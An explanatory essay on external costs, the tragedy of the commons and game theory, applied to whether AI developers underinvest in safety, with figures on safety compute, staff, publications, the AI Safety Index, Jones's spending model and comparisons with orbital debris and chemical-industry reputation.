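# The tragedy of the commons, external costs and underinvestment in the safety of new technology

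## What are an external cost and a tragedy of the commons?

An external cost, or externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people who had no say in the activity and aren't compensated for the cost. For example, smoke from a factory may dirty the neighbours' washing. A commons is a resource, such as an open pasture or a fishing ground, that is hard to keep people from using and that shrinks for everyone else when one person uses it. The tragedy is that the users ruin it, because each gains from taking more and bears only a share of the damage.

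External costs and the tragedy of the commons can both explain why a company that develops a risky technology, such as an oil well, a chemical plant or an AI model, might spend too little on preventing accidents. The company keeps the profit, while other people bear much of the harm. The harm from an accident has three parts: the company's own loss; the rivals' loss, which falls on other firms in the industry; and the public loss, which falls on everyone else.

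### Private and social cost

The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou worked out the theory of external costs in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. He compared two measures of what an extra unit of investment yields. The private net product is the part the investor receives, and the social net product is the total yield, good and bad, to everyone. Investors consider only the private net product, so where the two differ, they invest too much in some uses and too little in others. The two differ when A's service to a paying customer B also helps or harms outsiders. A cannot charge the outsiders who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them.

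Pigou gives examples of both external costs and external benefits. Someone who builds a factory in a residential area spoils the neighbouring sites and pays nothing for the damage. Other investments, such as lighthouses, scientific research and the prevention of smoke from factory chimneys, reward the investor too little. Preventing smoke is similar to preventing accidents, because the owner who cleans up a chimney pays the whole bill while the town gets cleaner buildings and has less laundry to do. The main difference is that smoke comes out every day, while an accident may never happen. The expected benefit of safety spending is therefore the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

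Pigou argued that a contract between A and B cannot close such a gap, because the harm falls on neither of them. The state can close it by taxing harmful investments and paying bounties (subsidies) for helpful ones.

Pigou also distinguished outsiders who make the same product as the investor from those who do not, which is roughly the distinction between rivals' loss and public loss. But not every loss to a rival is a cost to society. When a better production method lowers prices, customers gain as much as the old producers lose, so Pigou saw no reason to make the innovator pay. After an explosion at one plant, by contrast, a regulator might shut every plant of the same design, and customers would not get lower prices to offset the loss from the idle plants.

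### The pasture, the fishery and the cesspool

The idea of the commons is older. In *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833), the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd compared a farmer's own field with a common. If the field is already full, extra cattle eat what the farmer's other cattle would have eaten, and the farmer gains nothing. On a common, the extra cattle eat mostly grass that other people's animals would have eaten. Lloyd thought that both kinds of pasture have a saturation point, beyond which a prudent owner adds no more animals, but that the owner reaches it later on a common.

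The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon came to the problem by surveying the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in 1951. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that he found catches had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and that the fishermen earned little. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced such problems to the sea's fish yielding no economic rent, meaning no surplus of the catch's value over the cost of catching it. Nobody owns the fishing ground, so nobody can keep newcomers out, and they keep arriving as long as an average boat more than covers its costs.

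Gordon's model has four equations. The fish population is P = a − bL, where L is the catch. The catch is L = cEP, where E is fishing effort. The cost is C = qE and the surplus is R = L − C. In an invented example, a = 400, b = 1, c = 0.01 and q = 1, and effort is counted in boats. A fleet of 100 boats catches 200 units at a cost of 100, which leaves a surplus of 100, the most this fishery can give. But each boat is then landing two units for a cost of one, so more boats come. Entry stops at 300 boats, which catch 300 units at a cost of 300, leaving no surplus. The last boat to enter lands one unit and breaks even, but it adds only about a quarter of a unit to the total catch because it reduces the other boats' catch by about three quarters of a unit.

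One careful firm cannot change this. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes two US government biologists who wrote in 1919 about overfishing in Alaska. They observed that whatever one canner left in the water for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), which imagines a herdsman deciding whether to add one animal to his herd on a shared pasture. He receives all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of −1, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of it. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

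Hardin worried mainly about human population growth, and he apparently did not use the fishery economics of the 1950s. Karpoff argues that he therefore got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed free choice and growing numbers in a limited world, whereas Gordon had blamed open access, under which as few as two competitors can waste much of a resource's value. Karpoff seems right about this, and it matters for technology because an industry with only five firms can have a commons problem.

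Hardin added that pollution is the same tragedy "in a reverse way". People put sewage, chemicals or radioactive waste into the commons, instead of taking grass out as the herdsmen did, and each finds that their share of the damage costs them less than purifying the waste. He thought pollution needed a different remedy, taxes or coercive laws, because private property can protect a pasture but nobody can fence the air.

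The two problems are the same only if everyone who suffers from the waste also discharges some. Hardin's example of a factory on the bank of a stream does not meet that condition, because the people downstream may not own a factory. Herdsmen who ruin a pasture harm one another, and they could meet and set a limit. If the factory owners met to set a limit, they would consider only their own interest in clean water. Hardin's solution was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and here the people affected include those downstream.

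### Public goods and two games

McKean, in a text for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sorts goods by how easy it is to keep people out and by whether one person's use leaves less for others. Pastures, fisheries and environmental sinks (the air and water that absorb waste) belong to the same category, because it is hard to keep people out of them and each person's use leaves less for others. It is also hard to keep people from using a public good, but one person's use does not reduce it. Published safety research is a public good in this sense, since a firm can read a rival's paper on preventing explosions without using it up.

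| | Easy to shut people out | Hard to shut people out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use reduces it** | Private good: a sheep, a cake | Commons: a pasture, a fishery |
| **One person's use does not reduce it** | Club good: a subscription TV channel | Public good: a lighthouse, published safety research |

People tend to overuse a commons and undersupply a public good. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes both failures with the same small tables.

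In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet two who confess fare worse than two who stay silent. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives a version with these payoffs to one player:

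| Prisoner's dilemma: your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **You defect** | 4 | 2 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

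A stag hunt is a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is sure that the other will. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from a passage in Rousseau about a hunter who ought to stay at his post for a deer and runs off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2003), in *The Stag Hunt*, the book that followed, fills in the details: a hunter can catch a hare whatever the others do, nobody can catch a deer alone, and a deer is worth much more. With illustrative numbers:

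| Stag hunt: your payoff | The other hunts deer | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt deer** | 4 | 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |

In this game, nobody gains by deserting a partner who stays. A hunter deserts only for fear that the partner will, so a credible promise to stay solves the problem, which it would not do in a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms also illustrates the game with two men who sit side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one of them rows, the boat goes in circles. If they instead sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row whatever the other does. Skyrms calls this second case Prisoner's Delight.

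### Five firms and one safety measure

Suppose five firms use the same dangerous technology. If any one of them has a disaster, each of the five loses $100bn and the public loses $1,000bn, for a total of $1,500bn. The firm that causes the disaster loses $100bn, and its four rivals together lose $400bn.

A safety measure would cut one firm's chance of causing the disaster by one percentage point. The measure is worth $1bn to that firm, which is 1% of the $100bn the firm would lose in the disaster. It is worth $5bn to the five firms together and $15bn to society, and whether anyone buys it depends on its price.

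| Price of the measure | One firm alone | Five firms acting together | Net gain to society from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | buys | buy | $14.5bn |
| $3bn | refuses | buy | $12bn |
| $8bn | refuses | refuse | $7bn |
| $20bn | refuses | refuse | −$5bn |

If safety costs $0.5 billion, each firm buys it out of self-interest, which makes the situation a Prisoner's Delight. If it costs $20 billion, not buying it is best for everyone. The problem arises at the costs in the middle rows, where each firm does better by not buying safety even though everyone would be better off if all the firms bought it.

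When the measure costs $3bn, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm decides whether to buy it for its own operations, and every purchase is worth $1bn to each of the five firms. If all five buy, each pays $3bn and receives $5bn, a gain of $2bn. A firm that doesn't buy while the other four do gains $4bn. A firm that buys alone loses $2bn, and if nobody buys, nobody gains. Whatever the others do, a firm is $2bn better off not buying, so none of them buys. All five would sign an agreement that required all of them to buy.

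How the measure works can change the game. Suppose a shared warning system cuts the industry's risk by five points, but only if all five firms join. Each firm still pays $3bn and still comes out $2bn ahead if they all act. But a firm that stays out now gets nothing, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each firm will join if it trusts the other four to join.

If each measure costs $8bn, an agreement among the firms does not help. If all five bought, each would pay $8bn for a benefit of $5bn. Even if they were well informed and trusted one another completely, they would all agree not to buy, and none would have a reason to break that agreement. Each measure they turned down would have spared the public $10bn of expected harm.

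The rivals' loss accounts for the commons part of the gap between what a firm spends on safety and what society would want it to spend. The firms can close that part themselves by agreement, much as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that herders and fishers often do. The rivals' loss is also external to a firm that decides alone, but it stops being external once the rivals have a say in the decision. The public loss remains an external cost because the public has no say in the agreement.

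In principle, the public could join the bargain. Karpoff credits the economist Ronald Coase with showing in 1960 that such waste comes from unclear rights and costly contracting, which implies that the parties could bargain it away if rights were clear and contracts cheap. In the $8bn case, each measure costs a united industry $3bn more than it is worth to the industry, but the public would gain $10bn from it and so could benefit by paying the difference. But millions of people would have to organise and contribute, and each would do better to let the others pay, because their contribution is itself a public good. For harm on this scale, Pigou's remedy, in which the state acts for the outsiders, looks more practical than a private bargain.

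### Where each party stops

Firms rarely face a single yes-or-no purchase. They choose how much to spend. Let s be one firm's safety spending and p(s) the probability that it causes a disaster, which falls as s rises, though by less with each further dollar. A party that counts a loss of L wants the sum of the two costs, s + p(s)L, to be as small as possible. Another dollar is worth spending while it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar, so the party stops where

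−p′(s) × L = 1.

Here p′(s) is the change in probability per extra dollar, and the minus sign is there because this change is negative. L is $100bn for a firm on its own, $500bn for the five firms together and $1,500bn for society. Underinvestment in safety means spending below society's stopping point, where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone.

Suppose, for example, that p(s) = 0.1 × e^(−s), with s in billions of dollars. A firm that spends nothing then has a 10% chance of disaster, and each additional billion cuts the remaining risk by about 63%.

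| Whose loss counts | L | Spending per firm | Chance that the firm causes a disaster | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $100bn | $2.3bn | 1% | $15bn |
| All five firms' | $500bn | $3.9bn | 0.2% | $3bn |
| Society's | $1,500bn | $5.0bn | 0.07% | $1bn |

With these numbers, an agreement among the firms closes most of the gap between what each would spend alone and what society would want it to spend. The table slightly overstates what a lone firm would spend, because it assumes the firm can bear its full $100bn loss. A judgment-proof firm, one unable to pay for the harm it causes, would count less of that loss and spend less. The agreement closes most of the gap only because the public loss is just twice the industry's. If the public loss were $50,000bn, the firms would still agree to spend $3.9bn each, because their own losses would be unchanged. Society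 would want each to spend $8.5bn, and the expected harm that each firm leaves in place would be about $101bn.

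## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and is it too little?

Applying the stopping rule to AI requires knowing how much a developer spends on safety and how much expected harm the next dollar would prevent. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't seem to publish their safety budgets, and nobody has measured how much harm another dollar would prevent. Outsiders have to use partial measures: computing power, staff, published research and grades from a panel of experts.

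### Computing power

The most direct figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute (chip processing power) that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research led by AI, the share was about 12%.

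Safety work included alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Some work serves both safety and capability, so the share a company reports as safety depends on how it counts that work. Aditya Soni of Reuters reports that when compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and therefore called its figures conservative. If another 10% of the compute had served both equally, counting it as safety would have raised the reported share from 6% to 16%.

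Anthropic also warned that compute is an imperfect measure, because safety research usually needs less of it than training a large model does, and some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the industry also has no standard method of measurement. The figures cover a single week and might be quite different in a week with a big training run. Anthropic measured them itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

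The 6% excludes compute used to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If 73% of a developer's compute went to research and 6% of that went to safety, safety would get a little over 4% of the total.

There seems to be no comparable figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over the next four years. The pledge covered a fixed amount of compute, so its share of OpenAI's total shrinks as the company buys more. If the total grew tenfold, the pledged compute would be at most 2% of it.

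### Staff and publications

A headcount measures some of the human effort that compute misses. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) asked the developers for staff numbers, but they declined. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles at Olson's request. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

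The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who look for bugs to earn bounties, which inflates the number, but it must have missed staff whose public profiles give little detail. The 11,000 figure also covers all employees, presumably including sales staff and lawyers, so safety's share of the researchers is probably higher than 3.4%. Anthropic objected that the estimate of 119 safety staff at the company "materially understates" the true number. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called their figures too low, but none of the three supplied a better one. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a brief commentary on the column, puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 50 at Google DeepMind.

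Published research is easier to count than spending, but harder to interpret. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. The estimated share of research about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

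Readers soon found problems with Finke's study. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, so the fall may only reflect those missing posts. A more serious problem is that developers publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could use it. This makes safety look like a larger part of their work on language models than it is. Google DeepMind's figures are also biased the other way, because the company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models. Finke acknowledged that the study's measure has a doubtful connection to the real question.

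*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an estimate that 1–3% of all AI research publications, including those from universities as well as companies, are on safety.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers' safety practices rather than measuring the resources they devote to safety. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area scores to get each company's overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

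| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety, the weakest area, covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities: its strategy, monitoring of models used in-house, technical research and support for outside researchers. The institute also found that four of the leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

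The institute campaigns on AI policy as well as grading companies. In 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for opposing that policy. Some of the reviewers also campaign. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation.

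Companies also get better grades for disclosing more. The four companies that did not answer the survey got the four lowest scores. Perhaps careless companies don't answer surveys, or perhaps companies that say little get low marks whatever they do in private. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. But the best grade among the five companies that did answer was a C+, so even the most open developers fall well short of these reviewers' standards. The grades don't show whether spending more on safety would have raised them.

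### Why a low share might be enough

Even if Anthropic's 6% figure were accurate and typical of the industry, it would not show that developers spend too little. Underinvestment depends on how much harm one more dollar would prevent, which can't be inferred from a percentage of the research budget. In the example of five firms, the best amount for society was $5.0bn of safety spending per firm. That is 5% of a $100bn research budget but 25% of a $20bn one, so a 6% share would be slightly too much at the larger firm and far too little at the smaller one.

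Developers also have their own reasons to make their products safe. A model that follows its user's instructions is easier to sell than one that ignores them, and a developer's accounts may list the engineers who work on this as product staff. This is an example of a cheap safety measure that every firm buys out of self-interest. Some of the most useful safety work may be of this kind, and none of the counts would measure it properly.

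Companies could also exploit the blurred line between safety and capability work if the reported numbers had consequences. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capability work for a possible limit on the compute that companies use to improve their models. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid the limit, so they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as safety. Anthropic's counting rule also errs in that direction. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the user, model and purpose of every computing job and disclose the totals. They think that simple logging would be too easy to cheat, and that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the compute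 under audit, the error could be as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported.

Even with better accounting, deciding whether developers spend too little on safety would require a benchmark. Gan cites one proposed benchmark, a 2024 call from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Judging such a figure requires weighing the cost of safety against the harm it prevents.

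### Jones's model

The most explicit attempt to work out how much should be spent on AI safety is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much of its income a society should give up to make human extinction less likely.

The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption c and spending on safety x. After a period of ten years, the person either dies in a catastrophe, with probability δ(x), or lives on and enjoys a future worth V. The person chooses x to make

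u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

as large as possible. Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, and β is a discount for having to wait. The best choice is the point where

−δ′(x) × βV = u′(c).

This is the stopping rule again, with the value of a future life in place of the loss L. The right-hand side is what a dollar of consumption is worth to the person now.

Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk along the curve

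δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

With no safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Even unlimited spending can remove only a fraction φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk.

Jones takes the value of a life from US agencies that write safety rules. They use about $10 million, which is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. After adjusting for the ten years that will have passed and for discounting, Jones gets about 120 years' worth of consumption. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing that is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Since spending can remove only half of the risk, a person would pay at most 0.6 of a year's consumption for that reduction. Jones puts no value on future generations in the baseline.

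Solving the equation numerically, Jones finds that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result moves a good deal as the inputs change:

| Input | Baseline | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without any spending | 1% | 0.5%: spend 8.3% of GDP | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
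| Part of that which one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m: spend 8.3% | $15m: spend 20.2% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5: spend 16.9% | 20: spend 10.2% |
| Future people who count | none | | as many as are alive now: spend 29.5% |

More effective spending can raise or lower the best amount to spend on safety. Spending a lot isn't worthwhile if the money achieves little, and it isn't necessary if a smaller amount achieves enough. Jones finds that the best amount is zero when the risk is only 0.1%, or when spending is five times less effective than in the baseline.

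Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65% gave at least 1% of GDP. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 13% of the runs gave zero.

These percentages look too high, though, apparently because of a units error. The person in the model would pay at most 0.6 of a year's consumption to remove all of the removable risk. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' worth and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The equation seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years of spending. Counting all ten years' cost has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller, so at a 1% risk, the best spending in the baseline drops to zero. It would take a 10% risk to justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year, and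 a 5% risk to justify 8.3%. The simulations have the same problem, so more than a third of them should have come out at zero.

The case for large spending still holds after this correction if the risk is as high as many AI researchers believe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But these estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, and the 1% figure was meant to be cautious.

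Jones's assumption about effectiveness, however, is pessimistic. In the baseline, spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. If $3 trillion were enough to do that, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year, even at a 1% risk. If $300bn were enough, it would be roughly $170bn a year. Nobody knows which of these figures for effectiveness is closest to the truth. It is also doubtful that the field could quickly put such sums to good use, since Glass.ai could find only 373 full-time staff working in it at four leading developers.

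### Is current spending below the benchmark?

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of US GDP at more than $310bn a year and called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones is very likely right about the size of the gap, even without a total for current spending to check against. If developers gave 6% of their research budgets to safety, they would need budgets of about $5.2 trillion, a sixth of US GDP, to reach $310bn. At 16%, they would still need about $1.9 trillion. The comparison therefore depends little on what counts as safety work, and almost entirely on how large the risk is and how much the money would reduce it.

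Other economic work also favours spending more, but it rests on the same kind of guesses. Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low estimates of risk that they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". However, their 10% is the value of removing the risk entirely, and they don't show that research can do that. Shulman and Thornley argue that even without giving special weight to future generations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

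Gan's model is closer to a developer's actual decision. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts, and it starts with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. On those assumptions 5% is clearly too little, but Gan takes the risks and the effect of safety research from a scenario, not from data.

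Anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more and thinks money can remove a fair part of it should conclude that society spends far too little on safety, but that conclusion doesn't follow for someone who puts the risk well below 1% or doubts that more research would help. I find the first position more convincing, because even a modest chance of success would justify spending much more than anyone does now. But governments and charities could also pay for safety research, and no public data show how much of the shortfall is due to developers. Jones calls the external costs of AI developers' actions "huge", but the model has a single decision-maker who bears the whole loss, so it cannot explain why real developers would spend less. They might spend less because the loss falls on others, because they think the risk is small, or because they don't know what to spend the money on.

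## Which technological risks are a commons?

When an accident harms people other than those who caused it, the right remedy depends on who those people are. A resource is a commons if it is hard to keep anyone out and each person's use leaves less for everyone else. Crowded orbits meet both conditions, as does the public reputation of some industries. Much of the harm that people fear from AI doesn't involve a commons, and calling it a tragedy of the commons can suggest a remedy that wouldn't work.

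### Orbits

No satellite operator can keep others out of its path, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming any part of space. Every satellite adds to the risk of collision, and collisions scatter debris that threatens the remaining satellites. An operator that launches one more satellite gets all the revenue from it but bears only part of the extra risk, like Hardin's herdsman who adds one more animal to a shared pasture.

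Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, estimated this cost. They modelled launches and debris in low-Earth orbit up to 2040, first with free entry and then with a yearly fee on every satellite in orbit. The best fee rises from about $14,900 in 2020, or 0.7% of a satellite's average annual profit in 2015, to about $235,000, or 11%, by 2040. The fee would raise the industry's long-run value from about $600bn to about $3tn, mainly because operators would launch fewer satellites and so lose fewer to collisions.

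Cleaning up the debris would achieve much less. Even if somebody removed half of it every year at no cost, the industry would recover at most 9.5% of the value lost to free entry, and it might end up slightly worse off. Rao and colleagues explain that if operators will tolerate a 0.1% yearly risk of losing a satellite, they respond to cleaner orbits by launching more until the risk is back at 0.1%. Newcomers kept arriving in Gordon's fishery for the same reason.

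The dollar figures are rough, and the data end in 2017, before companies began launching constellations of thousands of satellites. The model also excludes a runaway chain of collisions, so its estimate of the gain is probably too low. The comparison between a fee and a clean-up is more reliable than either figure, because it follows from free entry. Nearly all the harm in the model falls on rival operators, so satellite operators share an interest in a limit, but they would need governments to apply it to newcomers.

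### An industry's reputation

In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that firms can also share a "reputation commons". Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this commons exists only when outsiders can't judge each firm by its own conduct, and instead judge the whole industry by whichever firm had the last accident. Each accident then uses up trust that all the firms depend on. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the first chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

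Barnett and King measured this effect in the US chemical industry. They tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. Before the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1%. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period. Each had many rivals, so the rivals' combined loss from an accident in those five years was probably larger than the loss to the firm that had it.

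After 1989, when the industry's trade association launched a safety programme called Responsible Care, the losses to other firms became negligible, but this doesn't show that the plants had become safer. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, reports that members of the programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members. Unlike a depleted fishery, an industry's reputation can be repaired with plant tours and advertising.

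Whether firms share a reputation depends on what outsiders can find out about each of them. Lenox argues that customers and campaigners who can measure a firm's performance and compare it with its rivals' will punish the firm at fault. Those who can do neither tend to go after the largest and most visible firm, or the whole industry. Better information could therefore end this kind of commons by giving each firm its own reputation, but satellite operators would still have to share orbits.

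*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014), a study of European chlorine companies accused of being unsafe, instead classifies reputation as a "weak link" public good, whose level depends on the worst contributor. Both labels make sense, because firms can benefit from the industry's good name without using it up, but an accident at one firm depletes it. The weak-link label is more useful in practice because it implies that careful firms may gain more by improving safety at the worst firm in the industry than by further improving their own.

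### Public goods and plain external costs

Published safety research is a public good, so nobody needs to ration it. The problem is getting someone to pay for it.

Lenox gives the example of a factory whose waste damages fisheries downstream. This harm is a plain external cost. As with Hardin's factory on a stream, an agreement among the polluters would not necessarily help the victims.

| Case | Who bears the harm or misses the benefit | What kind of problem it is | Remedy |
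|---|---|---|---|
| Debris in orbit | Mostly other operators | Commons | A fee or limit on satellites that also binds newcomers |
| An accident that discredits an industry | Rival firms | Commons, or weak-link public good | Rules that raise the standard of the worst firms, or information that lets outsiders tell firms apart |
| Too little published safety research | Everyone who could use it | Public good | Shared or public funding |
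| Waste that damages fisheries downstream | Outsiders | Plain external cost | A tax, a safety rule or a duty to pay damages |

A single accident can belong in more than one row. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska harmed people who fished there, a plain external cost, and it also harmed other oil companies. Barnett and King quote an executive at Amoco, a rival, who complained that the public now painted his company "with the same brush". The oil companies had a reason to agree on measures to protect their shared reputation, but that agreement need not have covered the harm to the fishers.

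### A game of AI guidelines

AI developers may share a reputation too, if an accident at one would turn the public or regulators against all of them. Most research on AI as a commons is instead about whether developers will hold back when they would lose something by doing so.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model researchers who decide whether to follow an ethical guideline. The researchers work in groups of N, such as laboratories. Each starts with an endowment of 1, and following the guideline costs a fraction c of it. If enough members of a group follow, the group is safe. If too few do, then with probability r every member loses a fraction m of the endowment, an expected loss of rm. The expected payoffs are:

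| | Enough members follow | Too few follow |
|---|---|---|
| **You follow** | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| **You ignore the guideline** | 1 | 1 − rm |

Within either column, ignoring the guideline pays better by c. Following pays only if it might move the group from the right-hand column to the left, which happens when the group is exactly one follower short. A researcher who cares only about the payoff should therefore follow if

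(probability of being one short) × rm > c.

Suppose that rm is 0.5, c is 0.1 and half the group must follow. A researcher working alone decides the outcome, and gains 0.5 for a cost of 0.1. In a group of four, the chance that exactly one of the other three follows can be as high as 44%, so following is worth up to 0.22, which can be more than its cost. In a group of twenty, the chance that exactly nine of the other nineteen follow is at most about 18%, so following is worth at most 0.09. This is less than its cost, so nobody should follow.

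The researchers in the model don't do this calculation. They imitate one another. In a population of 100, one researcher at a time compares payoffs with another and copies the other's choice with probability

1 / (1 + e^(5 × (own payoff − other's payoff))).

Researchers also experiment at random to some extent. Depending on the numbers, almost everyone ends up ignoring the guideline, almost everyone ends up following it, or the result depends on how many follow it at the start. The starting share matters for the groups of four in the example. Without experimentation, if fewer than about 8% of researchers follow the guideline at first, eventually none do. Otherwise, the share who follow it settles at about 69%.

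In their simulations, LaCroix and Mohseni find that the practice of following guidelines spreads more easily when it requires little sacrifice, when the perceived risk is high and when groups are small. They recommend aiming guidelines at individual laboratories or professional bodies, letting people choose whether to join, and limiting the number of demands in each document. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because behaviour in the model depends on perceived risk.

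The advice about cost seems sound, but the advice about small groups depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for the worst AI risks. In the model, a group that behaves well is safe whatever other groups do. A laboratory can protect itself from a scandal over its own research, but not from a catastrophe that another laboratory causes. If the harm spreads to everyone, the relevant group is the whole industry, however small its laboratories are. The game is also about a public good rather than a commons, despite the paper's title, because the followers give something up to provide protection that the whole group enjoys, and nobody depletes anything.

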